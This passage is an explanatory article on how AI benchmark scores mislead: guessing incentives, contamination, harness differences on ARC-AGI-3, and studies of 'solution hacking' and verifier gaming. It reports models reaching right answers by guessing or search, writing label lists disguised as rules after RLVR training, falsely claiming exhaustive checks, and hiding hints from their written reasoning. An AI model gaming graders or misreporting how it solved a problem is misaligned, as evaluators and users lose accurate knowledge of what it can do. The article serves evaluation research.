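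On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, pooling lowered the score of the strongest of 11 models from 95.5% to 92.3% and that of the weakest from 70.4% to 46.7%. The original format had therefore inflated weak models' scores most. Pooling also moved Gemma 3 12B ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Longer prompts can't explain the losses, because every model did at least as well as on the original test when the researchers kept the list equally long but replaced the wrong options with right answers from unrelated groups. All these scores are lower than the models' usual results because the researchers turned off or minimised extended reasoning.

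### Making wrong answers cost something

Correcting a score for chance adjusts for guesses after the test but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

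A penalty changes the incentive. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost *c* points and an abstention earn 0. A system that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* from answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence *t*, the evaluator sets *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t*, which gives

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

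The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Setting *t* to 1/*k* gives a blind guess an expected score of zero. With four options, the penalty is then a third of a point. A system that answers every question and gets 40% right scores 0.40 − 0.60/3, or 20%, the same as its chance-corrected score.

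The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. Ordinary scoring gives the first model 60 and the second 64. If each wrong answer loses one point, the first still scores 60, but the second drops to 28.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, so that a model can decide when to answer. They also want the main benchmarks to include it, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing. But a penalised score combines two abilities, knowing the answer and judging one's own confidence, so a model that knows more can score lower than one that knows less but judges its confidence better. For a claim about reasoning, publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers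 and abstentions separately is clearer.

These habits differ widely between models with similar accuracy. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five right answers from each pooled group on QuALITY and told the models they could answer "none". Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were about equally accurate on the questions that still had a right answer (75%), but Flash chose an answer for 28% of the questions whose right answer had been deleted, and Flash-Lite for 70%. Seven of the eight open-weight models did so for at least 87%. When ordinary multiple-choice questions listed "none of these" as an option, every model answered fewer of the impossible questions, but most also declined more of the answerable ones.

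Training can reinforce guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards based only on correctness often make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy and lead to more wrong answers in other subject areas. The paper's alternative has the model state its confidence and adds a penalty, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%.

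FrontierMath scores a wrong answer the same as a missing one, as Epoch AI tells models in its instructions, but its answers are hard to guess. They are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and Epoch AI puts the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematical work at less than 1%. On the 338 problems of the corrected version, blind guessing would add at most three or four correct answers on average. A solver can still spot a numerical pattern and submit the right number without proving it.

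### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Developers seldom disclose that data in full, so evaluators often check whether the questions are on the public web. *BenchMarker* searches for each question together with its answer, and a language model judges whether the results contain the item itself, not just an explanation of the relevant fact.

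The search found 47% of TruthfulQA questions and 45% of MMLU questions online. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the others. If exposure explained the whole gap, it would have raised their average MMLU score by about four points. But on eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models did worse on the questions found online, usually by one or two points. Removing the exposed questions did not change the models' ranking.

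That is weak evidence either way. The exposed questions may be easier or harder than the rest. The search also agreed with human checkers only 71% of the time, and it mostly erred by missing questions that people could find. The supposedly clean group therefore contains leaked questions, which makes the effect of exposure look smaller than it is.

A freshly written parallel test gives a better comparison. GSM1k is a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. A model that learned the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new set. If a model falls from 90% to 82%, the eight points estimate its score inflation, provided the two sets are equally hard. If the new set is three points harder, the estimate is five. Comparing models reduces this problem. If one model loses eight points and another of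 similar ability loses one, greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Rewording the old problems or changing their numbers is a variant that takes less work. A parallel test works only while its questions stay out of training data, so its developers must keep it private or accept that it will soon be contaminated too.

Dated questions avoid some of that secrecy. LiveCodeBench records the release dates of its programming problems, so evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its training data ended. LiveBench adds new questions regularly, and MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Anyone can inspect the questions, but they change over time, so comparing a score from March with one from September may require rerunning the older model on the new set. New competitions are also small, and a score of 50% on 30 problems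 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either side. Reiter points out in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that a date offers little protection when the model can search the web during the test.

Hidden test sets can stay the same for longer, so scores from different years remain comparable. The organisers keep the questions private and run the models themselves, which means outsiders can't repeat the test or check it for mistakes. FrontierMath contained many faulty problems before Epoch AI reviewed it, and few outsiders could have noticed them. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that people who can't see the problems also don't know what kind of mathematics a given score represents. The secrecy is incomplete too, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

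A benchmark of unsolved problems can be published in full, because nobody can leak a solution that doesn't exist yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with each conjecture stated in Lean so that a program can check the proofs. The questions and the testing software are public. Once a solution is published, however, later models could learn it. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how hard the problems are or, in some collections, whether they have solutions at all. A related set contains 50 open problems, and its creators estimate that 10% to 40% of them are unsolvable in the required form.

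### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks combine several of these defences. Their organiser, ARC Prize, wants to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so recalled answers should be of little use. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a solution. Anyone can play the 25 public games, but the main published scores come from a separate set called Semi-Private.

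The scoring also discourages trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a system that needs more actions counts as less efficient, so one that finds the solution after hundreds of random moves gets less credit than one that understood the game. Although people can solve all of the games, individual players don't necessarily solve every one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% under this measure.

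In September 2026, ARC Prize published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private set, 62.7% and 99.9%, each from a different harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features built by OpenAI to also preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories into summaries.

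| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had described the likely cause in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support this explanation.

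The adapter preserves what the model has worked out for itself and gives it no answers or other shortcuts, so the model still has to explore each game and discover its rules. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is therefore neither evidence of cheating nor score inflation in the sense used here. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. It now publishes both scores, clearly labelled.

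A comparison is misleading when its scores come from different harnesses. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the older model's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains in correcting the outlet's own coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but it is 37 points smaller than the reported one.

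A hidden set also can't show how much a developer prepared for the format. The public games reveal the style of the test, so a company could train its models on thousands of similar games without seeing any hidden ones. This training might teach a general skill or one that works only in small games with fixed rules. ARC Prize notes that the games are far simpler than the real world, and does not claim that Astra's result shows human-level general intelligence.

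## Correct answers without the required reasoning

Even on a secret test without answer options, a model can find the right number by a method that avoids the reasoning the problem's author wanted to test, and a grader that compares only final answers will give it full marks. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers read through one model's correct answers to MATH and found incomplete or incorrect reasoning behind 8% of them on average, and behind 30% at the hardest level. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly counts correct answers whose working skips an essential step or shows a misunderstanding of a concept.

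Ren and colleagues study a related fault they call solution hacking, in which a shortcut replaces the step that made the problem worth setting. A hacked solution may contain no mistakes.

### What counts as a hack

The definition starts from two things that belong to each problem: the capability its author wanted to test, and the set of methods that experts in the field accept as ways of using that capability. A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, it substitutes a strategy from outside that set. Ren and colleagues turn this into three questions:

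- **Targeted crux:** Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem exists to test? Guessing an incidental value along the way doesn't count.
- **Capability bypass:** Does the strategy replace the capability, or is it just a different way of using it?
- **Derivational support:** Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

They found five recurring strategies, plus a mixed remainder. The percentages are shares of the hacks in each subject.

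| Strategy | What the model does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on the answer by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula and checks it or fits its constants | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
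| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer, often from memory, and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

These shares are rough. An earlier version of the detector agreed with the experts on the category of only 48% of the hacks that both had flagged.

In one problem, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number *N*. Each prime must be close to the sixth root of *N*, about 200,162, so the model tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one product equaled *N*. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the model used a local search instead of a derivation from number theory.

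The example is less clear than they suggest. Every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so any six primes whose product is *N* must be the answer. The final multiplication therefore proves the result, so the solution seems to pass the question about derivational support. It is a hack only if the author wanted a method that avoids search.

Testing candidate answers is legitimate when the data have already narrowed the field and the check excludes the alternatives. Two chemistry solutions both identify an unknown metal salt by trying out compounds, but only one meets these conditions. In the clean solution, the model first used the measurements to derive an equation linking the mass of the metal to the mass of the rest of the salt. It then tried iron, checked every stated condition and used the same equation to rule out the other candidates. In the hacked solution, the model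 recalled thallium sulfate and checked that it is 81% metal by mass, as the problem stated. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

Similarly, a solver may cite and apply an established theorem, but not in place of the proof that the problem requires. One problem asked for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. A model wrote that the maximum for 2*m* points "is known to be" 2*m*² − 2*m* + 2, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted *m* = 519. It did not prove that no tour is longer, which was the whole problem.

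### How the study measured it

Ren and colleagues collected answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They sampled 300 solutions, of which a preliminary automatic audit had flagged 107. PhD-level experts then labelled each solution as hacked or clean without seeing the audit's results, and judged 35.2% to be hacked.

The researchers used 180 of these labels to refine the detector and kept 120 for a final test. The detector is a panel of the same three models, which read the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and decide by majority vote. If a panel member wrote the solution, only the other two models vote, and it counts as a hack only if both classify it as one.

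The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. That is modest, because a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on about 65%, the share the experts called clean. In chemistry the panel's agreement was 64.9%, slightly below the 67% that such a detector would have reached, so the chemistry figures deserve little weight.

With this panel, the researchers audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models. They report four quantities:

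- **Accuracy** is the share of all problems with a correct final answer.
- The **hack ratio** is the share of all solutions that the panel flags. It includes shortcuts that ended in a wrong answer, although the formal definition covers only right ones.
- The **hack ratio among correct answers** is the share of credited answers that the panel flags.
- **Derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA)** is the share of all problems answered correctly without a hack.

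A simple product links accuracy, the hack ratio among correct answers and DAA:

DAA = accuracy × (1 − hack ratio among correct answers)

For GPT-5.5, this gives 48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models, but on DAA it falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview:

| Model | Accuracy | Hack ratio | Among correct answers | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
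| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The change at the top is suggestive but not conclusive, because with about 320 solutions per model, each DAA near 40% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Kimi-K3 also failed to produce a response to 7.2% of the problems.

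The comparison with Gemini is also uneven because Gemini sits on the panel. Both remaining judges must agree to flag one of its solutions, while two votes out of three are enough to flag one of GPT-5.5's. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring unanimity made a panel's verdicts on proofs more precise, while majority voting caught more cases. In a shared sample that Ren and colleagues used to compare judges, a majority flagged 29.5% of solutions and all three judges flagged 22.0%. Raising Gemini's 8.2% flag rate in the same proportion gives 11% and a DAA of about 39%, which is still above GPT-5.5's, but only by one percentage point.

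The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.7-Max, one of the models they tested. The results don't obviously favour Qwen3.7-Max, since its DAA of 37.5% was close to GPT-5.5's.

### Difficulty and model versions

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The two higher figures seem to come mainly from the six models that the researchers tested first, which included the weak GPT-4.1. The paper's overall hack ratio of 33.2% is the average for those six, while the average for all eleven models is 28.6%. When Ren and colleagues kept only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates rose less steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

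Factors other than difficulty also affect the hack ratio. PHYBench, a set of physics problems, is among the hardest benchmarks in the study but had a hack ratio of only 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers suggest the ratio may be lower because physics problems often ask for a formula, which is harder to find by trial and error than a whole number. However, the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

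To follow changes over time, they compared successive versions of three model families on 289 problems. For each family, a single judge from outside it audited every version. This avoids the uneven voting rule, but the levels aren't comparable between families.

| Family | Hack ratio, oldest version to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT (5.1, 5.2, 5.4) | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro (2.5, 3, 3.1) | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
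| Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8) | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

On 289 problems, the latest changes in shortcut use for GPT and Gemini are too small to distinguish from chance, but the rise from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 is large enough. That rise appeared with every judge the researchers tried, and Opus 4.8 was also less accurate. A newer version can therefore rely on shortcuts more than the one it replaces.

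### Are the hack ratios lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues describe all their hack ratios as lower bounds because, among the labelled solutions, the panel missed 40 of 103 hacks (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). The misses outnumbered the false flags, so the panel's total was slightly too low.

Whether this happens elsewhere depends on how common hacks are. With these error rates, misses and false alarms cancel when the true hack ratio is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.39), or about 30%. The panel counts too few hacks when the true ratio is above that and too many when it is below. Seven of the eleven models have a published hack ratio below 30%, so by this estimate their figures are too high. Correcting for grader errors would reduce GPT-5.5's hack ratio from 22% to about 12%.

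But the correction can't be right for every model either. Kimi-K3's hack ratio is 12.3%, which is lower than a 17% false-alarm rate would produce even if the model never took a shortcut. On the easy problems, the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions, so its false-alarm rate there can't be much above 2%. The panel's error rates therefore vary with the problems and the models.

Part of the reason is that the researchers deliberately included many solutions that had looked suspicious in the preliminary audit when they chose the 300. A similar detector is likely to wrongly flag the clean solutions among these, so the sample probably exaggerates the false-alarm rate. It probably also exaggerates the share of hacks detected, because it contains too few well-disguised ones.

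An appendix gives a better correction for the preliminary audit. Of the solutions they checked, experts judged about 63% of those the audit had flagged to be hacks, and about 21% of those it had not. Weighting these two shares by how often the audit flagged solutions in the wider collection raises the estimated hack rates for the three models whose solutions were labelled from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. This supports the claim that the audit under-counts hacks, but only for the preliminary audit and those three models. The experts labelled no solutions by GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3 or the other six models.

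The published ratios are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low. A different lower bound is easier to defend. If experts find hacks in about a fifth of the solutions that a detector passes, and in a larger share of those it flags, then at least about a fifth of all the solutions contain hacks, regardless of how many the detector flags. For GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on hard problems, this conclusion depends on the experts' labels, not on the panel.

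The increase with difficulty also seems real, although its size is uncertain. A false-alarm rate that rose from near zero to 17% could account for much of the difference between easy and hard problems, but not all of it, since even the strongest models reached 26.3% on the hardest set. The data aren't sufficient to calculate an exact DAA for each model or to rank models whose DAAs are a few points apart. That would take expert labels on a random sample of each model's correct answers.

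### Telling models not to take shortcuts

An evaluator can also ask models to avoid shortcuts and measure how much of the score remains. Ren and colleagues wrote four such instructions, each of which let the model say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The ban-list version names the forbidden strategies. The necessity version requires a proof that the answer is the only possible one. The guardrail version explains how the solution will earn credit and permits exhaustive search where that is the proper method. The pre-commit version requires the model to name its method before it starts and, at the end, to mark each key step as derived or guessed.

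They tried these on the three panel models, with 1,008 solutions to competition and frontier problems for each version:

| Instruction | Accuracy | DAA | Hack ratio | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Ban-list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

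Banning shortcuts did not raise DAA, and the models mostly abstained on the problems where they lost credit. Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive the hacked answers properly, the ban would have led them to do so more often, and DAA would have risen.

That reading fits the results for the guardrail and the ban-list, which hardly changed DAA. The pre-commit instruction had more mixed results. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from hacked answers and 3.4 from answers the panel considered clean. Nearly all the clean losses came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose DAA fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's fell by less than a point. In physics, where hacks had contributed only 1.4 points of accuracy, the instruction reduced DAA by 5.8 points by making models give up on problems they could solve.

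On some competition problems, the ban did lead models to produce proper derivations. DAA in mathematics rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under the necessity instruction. The models had been taking shortcuts on those problems even though they could derive the answers, so a low DAA under the standard prompt would have understated their ability.

The fall in the hack ratio may also partly reflect shortcuts written up as derivations. The researchers built the instructions and the panel from the same expert labels, so the instructions describe fairly precisely what the panel looks for. The panel could miss such shortcuts, since many of the hacks missed by the preliminary audit had explanations that read like analysis. In one, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that it was 23² × 1,867.

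### Checking every step

Step-by-step grading is an older and more common response to right answers with poor reasoning. It detects hacks poorly because it checks for mistakes, and a hack such as a numerical search can be flawless at every step. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on solutions with correct answers, it flagged 85% of the hacked solutions but also 53% of the clean ones, mostly for small slips.

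*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark that clearly shows the gap between correct answers and sound working. It has 200 original olympiad-level inequality problems, each reworded so that its answer can be checked. A model must find the best constant in an inequality or say which relation holds between two expressions. One automatic judge checks the answer, and four others check the working for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, careless approximation and arithmetic errors. A solution counts only if it passes all five checks.

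Grok 3 mini had the highest answer accuracy, 71.5%, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed every judge. OpenAI's o3 answered 37.0% correctly, and 21.0% of its solutions passed every judge, the best overall result. So about one in twelve of Grok 3 mini's correct answers had acceptable reasoning, compared with more than half of o3's.

Solutions usually failed because of a logical gap, which the judges found in 85% of solutions on average. A gap means missing reasoning if the model had no argument, but not if it had one and omitted a step as obvious. The arithmetic judge was also unreliable, agreeing with people on 71% of the trial examples, though it failed few solutions. The default limit on output length was too low for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of problems correctly under that limit, but 43% of its solutions passed all five judges in a later test on 40 problems.

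Other work suggests that many reasoning errors are harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that reached the right answer despite containing a mistake. In eight, the model repaired the mistake or abandoned the line of thought that contained it. In seven, the mistake was in a side remark, and in seven more it was a miscalculation too small to affect the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses several models to find defects, reports a similar pattern on a 2026 mathematics competition. One model's correct solutions had an average of 0.99 defects each, but only 0.17 that the jury considered fatal. Its wrong solutions averaged 2.31 fatal defects. Counting all errors would therefore greatly overstate the number of lucky answers.

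### Grading proofs

A problem that asks for a proof has no final number to guess. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added others later. Each model tried every problem four times. For each problem, two experienced competitors graded the proofs out of seven points. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven models scored below 5%, although several of them did well in competitions that ask for numerical answers.

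The failures resembled the shortcuts in the table above. Models checked small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, which often gives the right number but doesn't prove that it's right. They also almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

Those scores are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the group that runs the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad, with people reviewing all the grades. Leading models can now do more than guess at olympiad problems. But six problems are too few to rank models, as the paper cautions. Strong competition proofs also don't guarantee reliable arguments elsewhere. MathArena's staff also alter statements from recent research to make them false, then ask models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 71.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for GPT-5.4 and 4.5% for Claude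 Opus 4.6.

Expert grading is slow, so evaluators want models to do it. Models graded poorly in 2025, when Petrov and colleagues gave automatic graders a marking scheme and a correct solution, and o3-mini still awarded its own proofs 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from human graders. A year later, GPT-5.4 matched the human grades almost exactly on the proofs that *Beyond Benchmarks* compares, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 still graded too generously. Gemini gave Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, while the final human grade was 47.0%.

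Locating an error is harder than noticing that one exists. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 could tell in 88% of cases whether an olympiad-style proof was correct, but gave the exact verdict, including the first wrong step, in only 72%. Adding evidence from a formal proof system raised these figures to 94% and 81%.

Long proofs are also harder to get fully right, because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. On one multi-step task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 98% of individual steps right but only 79% of whole proofs. An error rate of 2% per step is enough to invalidate about a third of 20-step proofs.

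### Proofs that a machine can check

If a model writes its proof in Lean, Lean can check the argument, so no judge is needed. This now works well for some kinds of problem, including many inequalities. *IneqAgent* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs for 175 of 186 inequality problems (94%). These aren't the IneqMath problems, so the result doesn't measure progress on that benchmark.

Research mathematics is much harder to formalise. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 produced a valid Lean proof for 17.1% of 41 problems from recent papers, while it answered 74.1% of a separate set of research questions that needed only a final answer. The gap doesn't measure guessing, because the problems differ and a model can understand an argument but fail to formalise it. A single formal proof may need thousands of lines of code about concepts that nobody has yet defined in Lean.

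Translating the problem into Lean is still the least reliable step. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), two model judges each found that only about 26% of the machine-written formal statements they assessed agreed with the reference version. MathArena therefore has an expert check each formal statement before testing any models.

A valid formal proof also settles only one of the three questions in the definition of solution hacking, whether the answer has derivational support. It doesn't show that the model used the capability the author had in mind, because Lean accepts both proofs that check every case by computer and proofs built on a new idea. If the benchmark is supposed to measure insight, a case-by-case proof could still be a shortcut.

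### Why should the method matter?

One objection is that people who use a model often want the right answer and don't care how the model got it. The data partly support this. The published ratios imply that GPT-5.5's flagged solutions were correct about 46% of the time and its clean ones about 49%, so its shortcuts were almost as reliable as its derivations. Shortcuts were much less reliable than derivations for weaker models such as GPT-4.1, whose flagged solutions were correct 7% of the time and clean ones 14%.

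For such a user, accuracy is the right measure, provided the test resembles the work. But shortcuts succeed on benchmarks partly because the answers are short and easy to check. A physicist who needs a new formula, or an engineer who has to justify a design, can't rely on a score that a model got by trying whole numbers. A benchmark score can be evidence that a model gives correct answers without being evidence that it reasons scientifically. Publishing both accuracy and DAA lets readers choose the figure that fits their purpose.

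DAA also makes no sense for questions that test recall. When Ren and colleagues ran an early version of their audit on general-knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions, because recalling the answer was the proper method. They advise reporting DAA only for subjects that depend on derivation, and auditing benchmarks that mix subjects, such as Humanity's Last Exam, one subject at a time.

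Experts may also disagree about which methods count. Only one expert labelled each of the 300 solutions, so we can't tell how often two would have agreed, and the experts themselves marked some cases as borderline. The automatic judges differed on a shared set of 300 solutions, where Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, Gemini 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Ren and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions hold even with the most lenient judge, but the percentages depend heavily on which judge is used. Benchmark authors could settle many of these cases, including the problem of the six primes, by writing down in advance the step each problem is meant to test and the methods they accept.

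The last objection is that a written derivation may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model could likewise recall or guess a result, then write a derivation that leads to it.

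One reply is that DAA can be a grade for the argument, even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model. Mathematicians judge proofs this way, without asking whether the author guessed the theorem first. A valid derivation is evidence that the model can produce one.

This reply is sound when the grader can tell a valid derivation from a convincing imitation, but the panel often could not. It also leaves the comparison between models biased, because a model that admits to guessing is easy to flag. In one audited solution, the model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before checking a candidate. If another model presented the same guess as a deduction, the panel would be more likely to pass it. Differences in the hack ratio, including the falls between versions and the rise at Claude Opus 4.8, could therefore partly reflect how candidly each model describes its work.

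## Checking whether a solution survives a changed problem

A grader that reads derivations can miss a shortcut that a model has written up well. Another way to find shortcuts is to change a detail of the problem that shouldn't matter, such as the names of the objects. The change makes a solution fail if it depends on that detail, but not if it uses the intended reasoning. Geirhos and colleagues revealed the shortcut in their star-and-moon classifier by moving the shapes.

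### Renaming the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues introduced a strict version of this test, called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their tasks give a model some labelled examples and ask for the general rule behind them. The smallest example has two trains. Train 0 has a red car and is eastbound, and train 1 has a blue car and is westbound. The model must state a minimal rule that picks out the eastbound trains by their attributes. The test has four steps:

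1. The model writes one answer. A genuine rule would be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A shortcut would be a list of labels, "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".
2. The grader applies the answer to the two trains and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. The rule and the list both pass.
3. The evaluator renames every train and car, so that train 0 becomes t1 and train 1 becomes t2. The colours stay the same, and each train keeps its car.
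4. The grader applies the same answer to the renamed trains. The rule still passes, because t1 carries a red car. The list fails, because it contains no label for t1 or t2.

The two versions of the problem are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure. An answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut. The model answers only once, so the failure can't be due to bad luck on a second attempt or to a harder question. Evaluators also don't need to see the model's reasoning, which many companies keep private.

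### Shortcuts by model, effort and difficulty

Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. The models trained without RLVR produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All the models together produced 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano accounts for almost three quarters of the total, but the other models show the same pattern, with about four shortcuts in the easier levels and 130 in the harder ones.

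The published counts also show what the original grader would have reported. On the 250 hardest tasks, it would have reversed the order of three OpenAI models:

| Model | Passed both checks | Shortcuts | Score with the first check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |

Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of the hardest tasks for which it found a genuine rule from 8% to 44%. However, the model also submitted more lists when it didn't find a rule.

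The results suggest a link between RLVR and shortcuts, but RLVR doesn't always lead to them. Two open models trained with it, Olmo-3 7B and Olmo-3 32B, produced no shortcuts, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, produced 13. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. Among the models trained without RLVR, the Ministral 3 reasoning models had fewer chances to produce a shortcut because only about half of their answers were in valid logical notation, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 always answered in valid notation.

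Some of the lists looked like rules. In one case, GPT-5 named individual cars and wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any one of them. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal the shortcut. But the task required a rule, so a model that was only following the format could have written the same thing, and the outputs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

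### Training with each grader

To test whether a weak grader can cause this behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps under conditions that differed only in the grader. One copy's reward came from the check on the original names, and the other's came from the check on the renamed objects.

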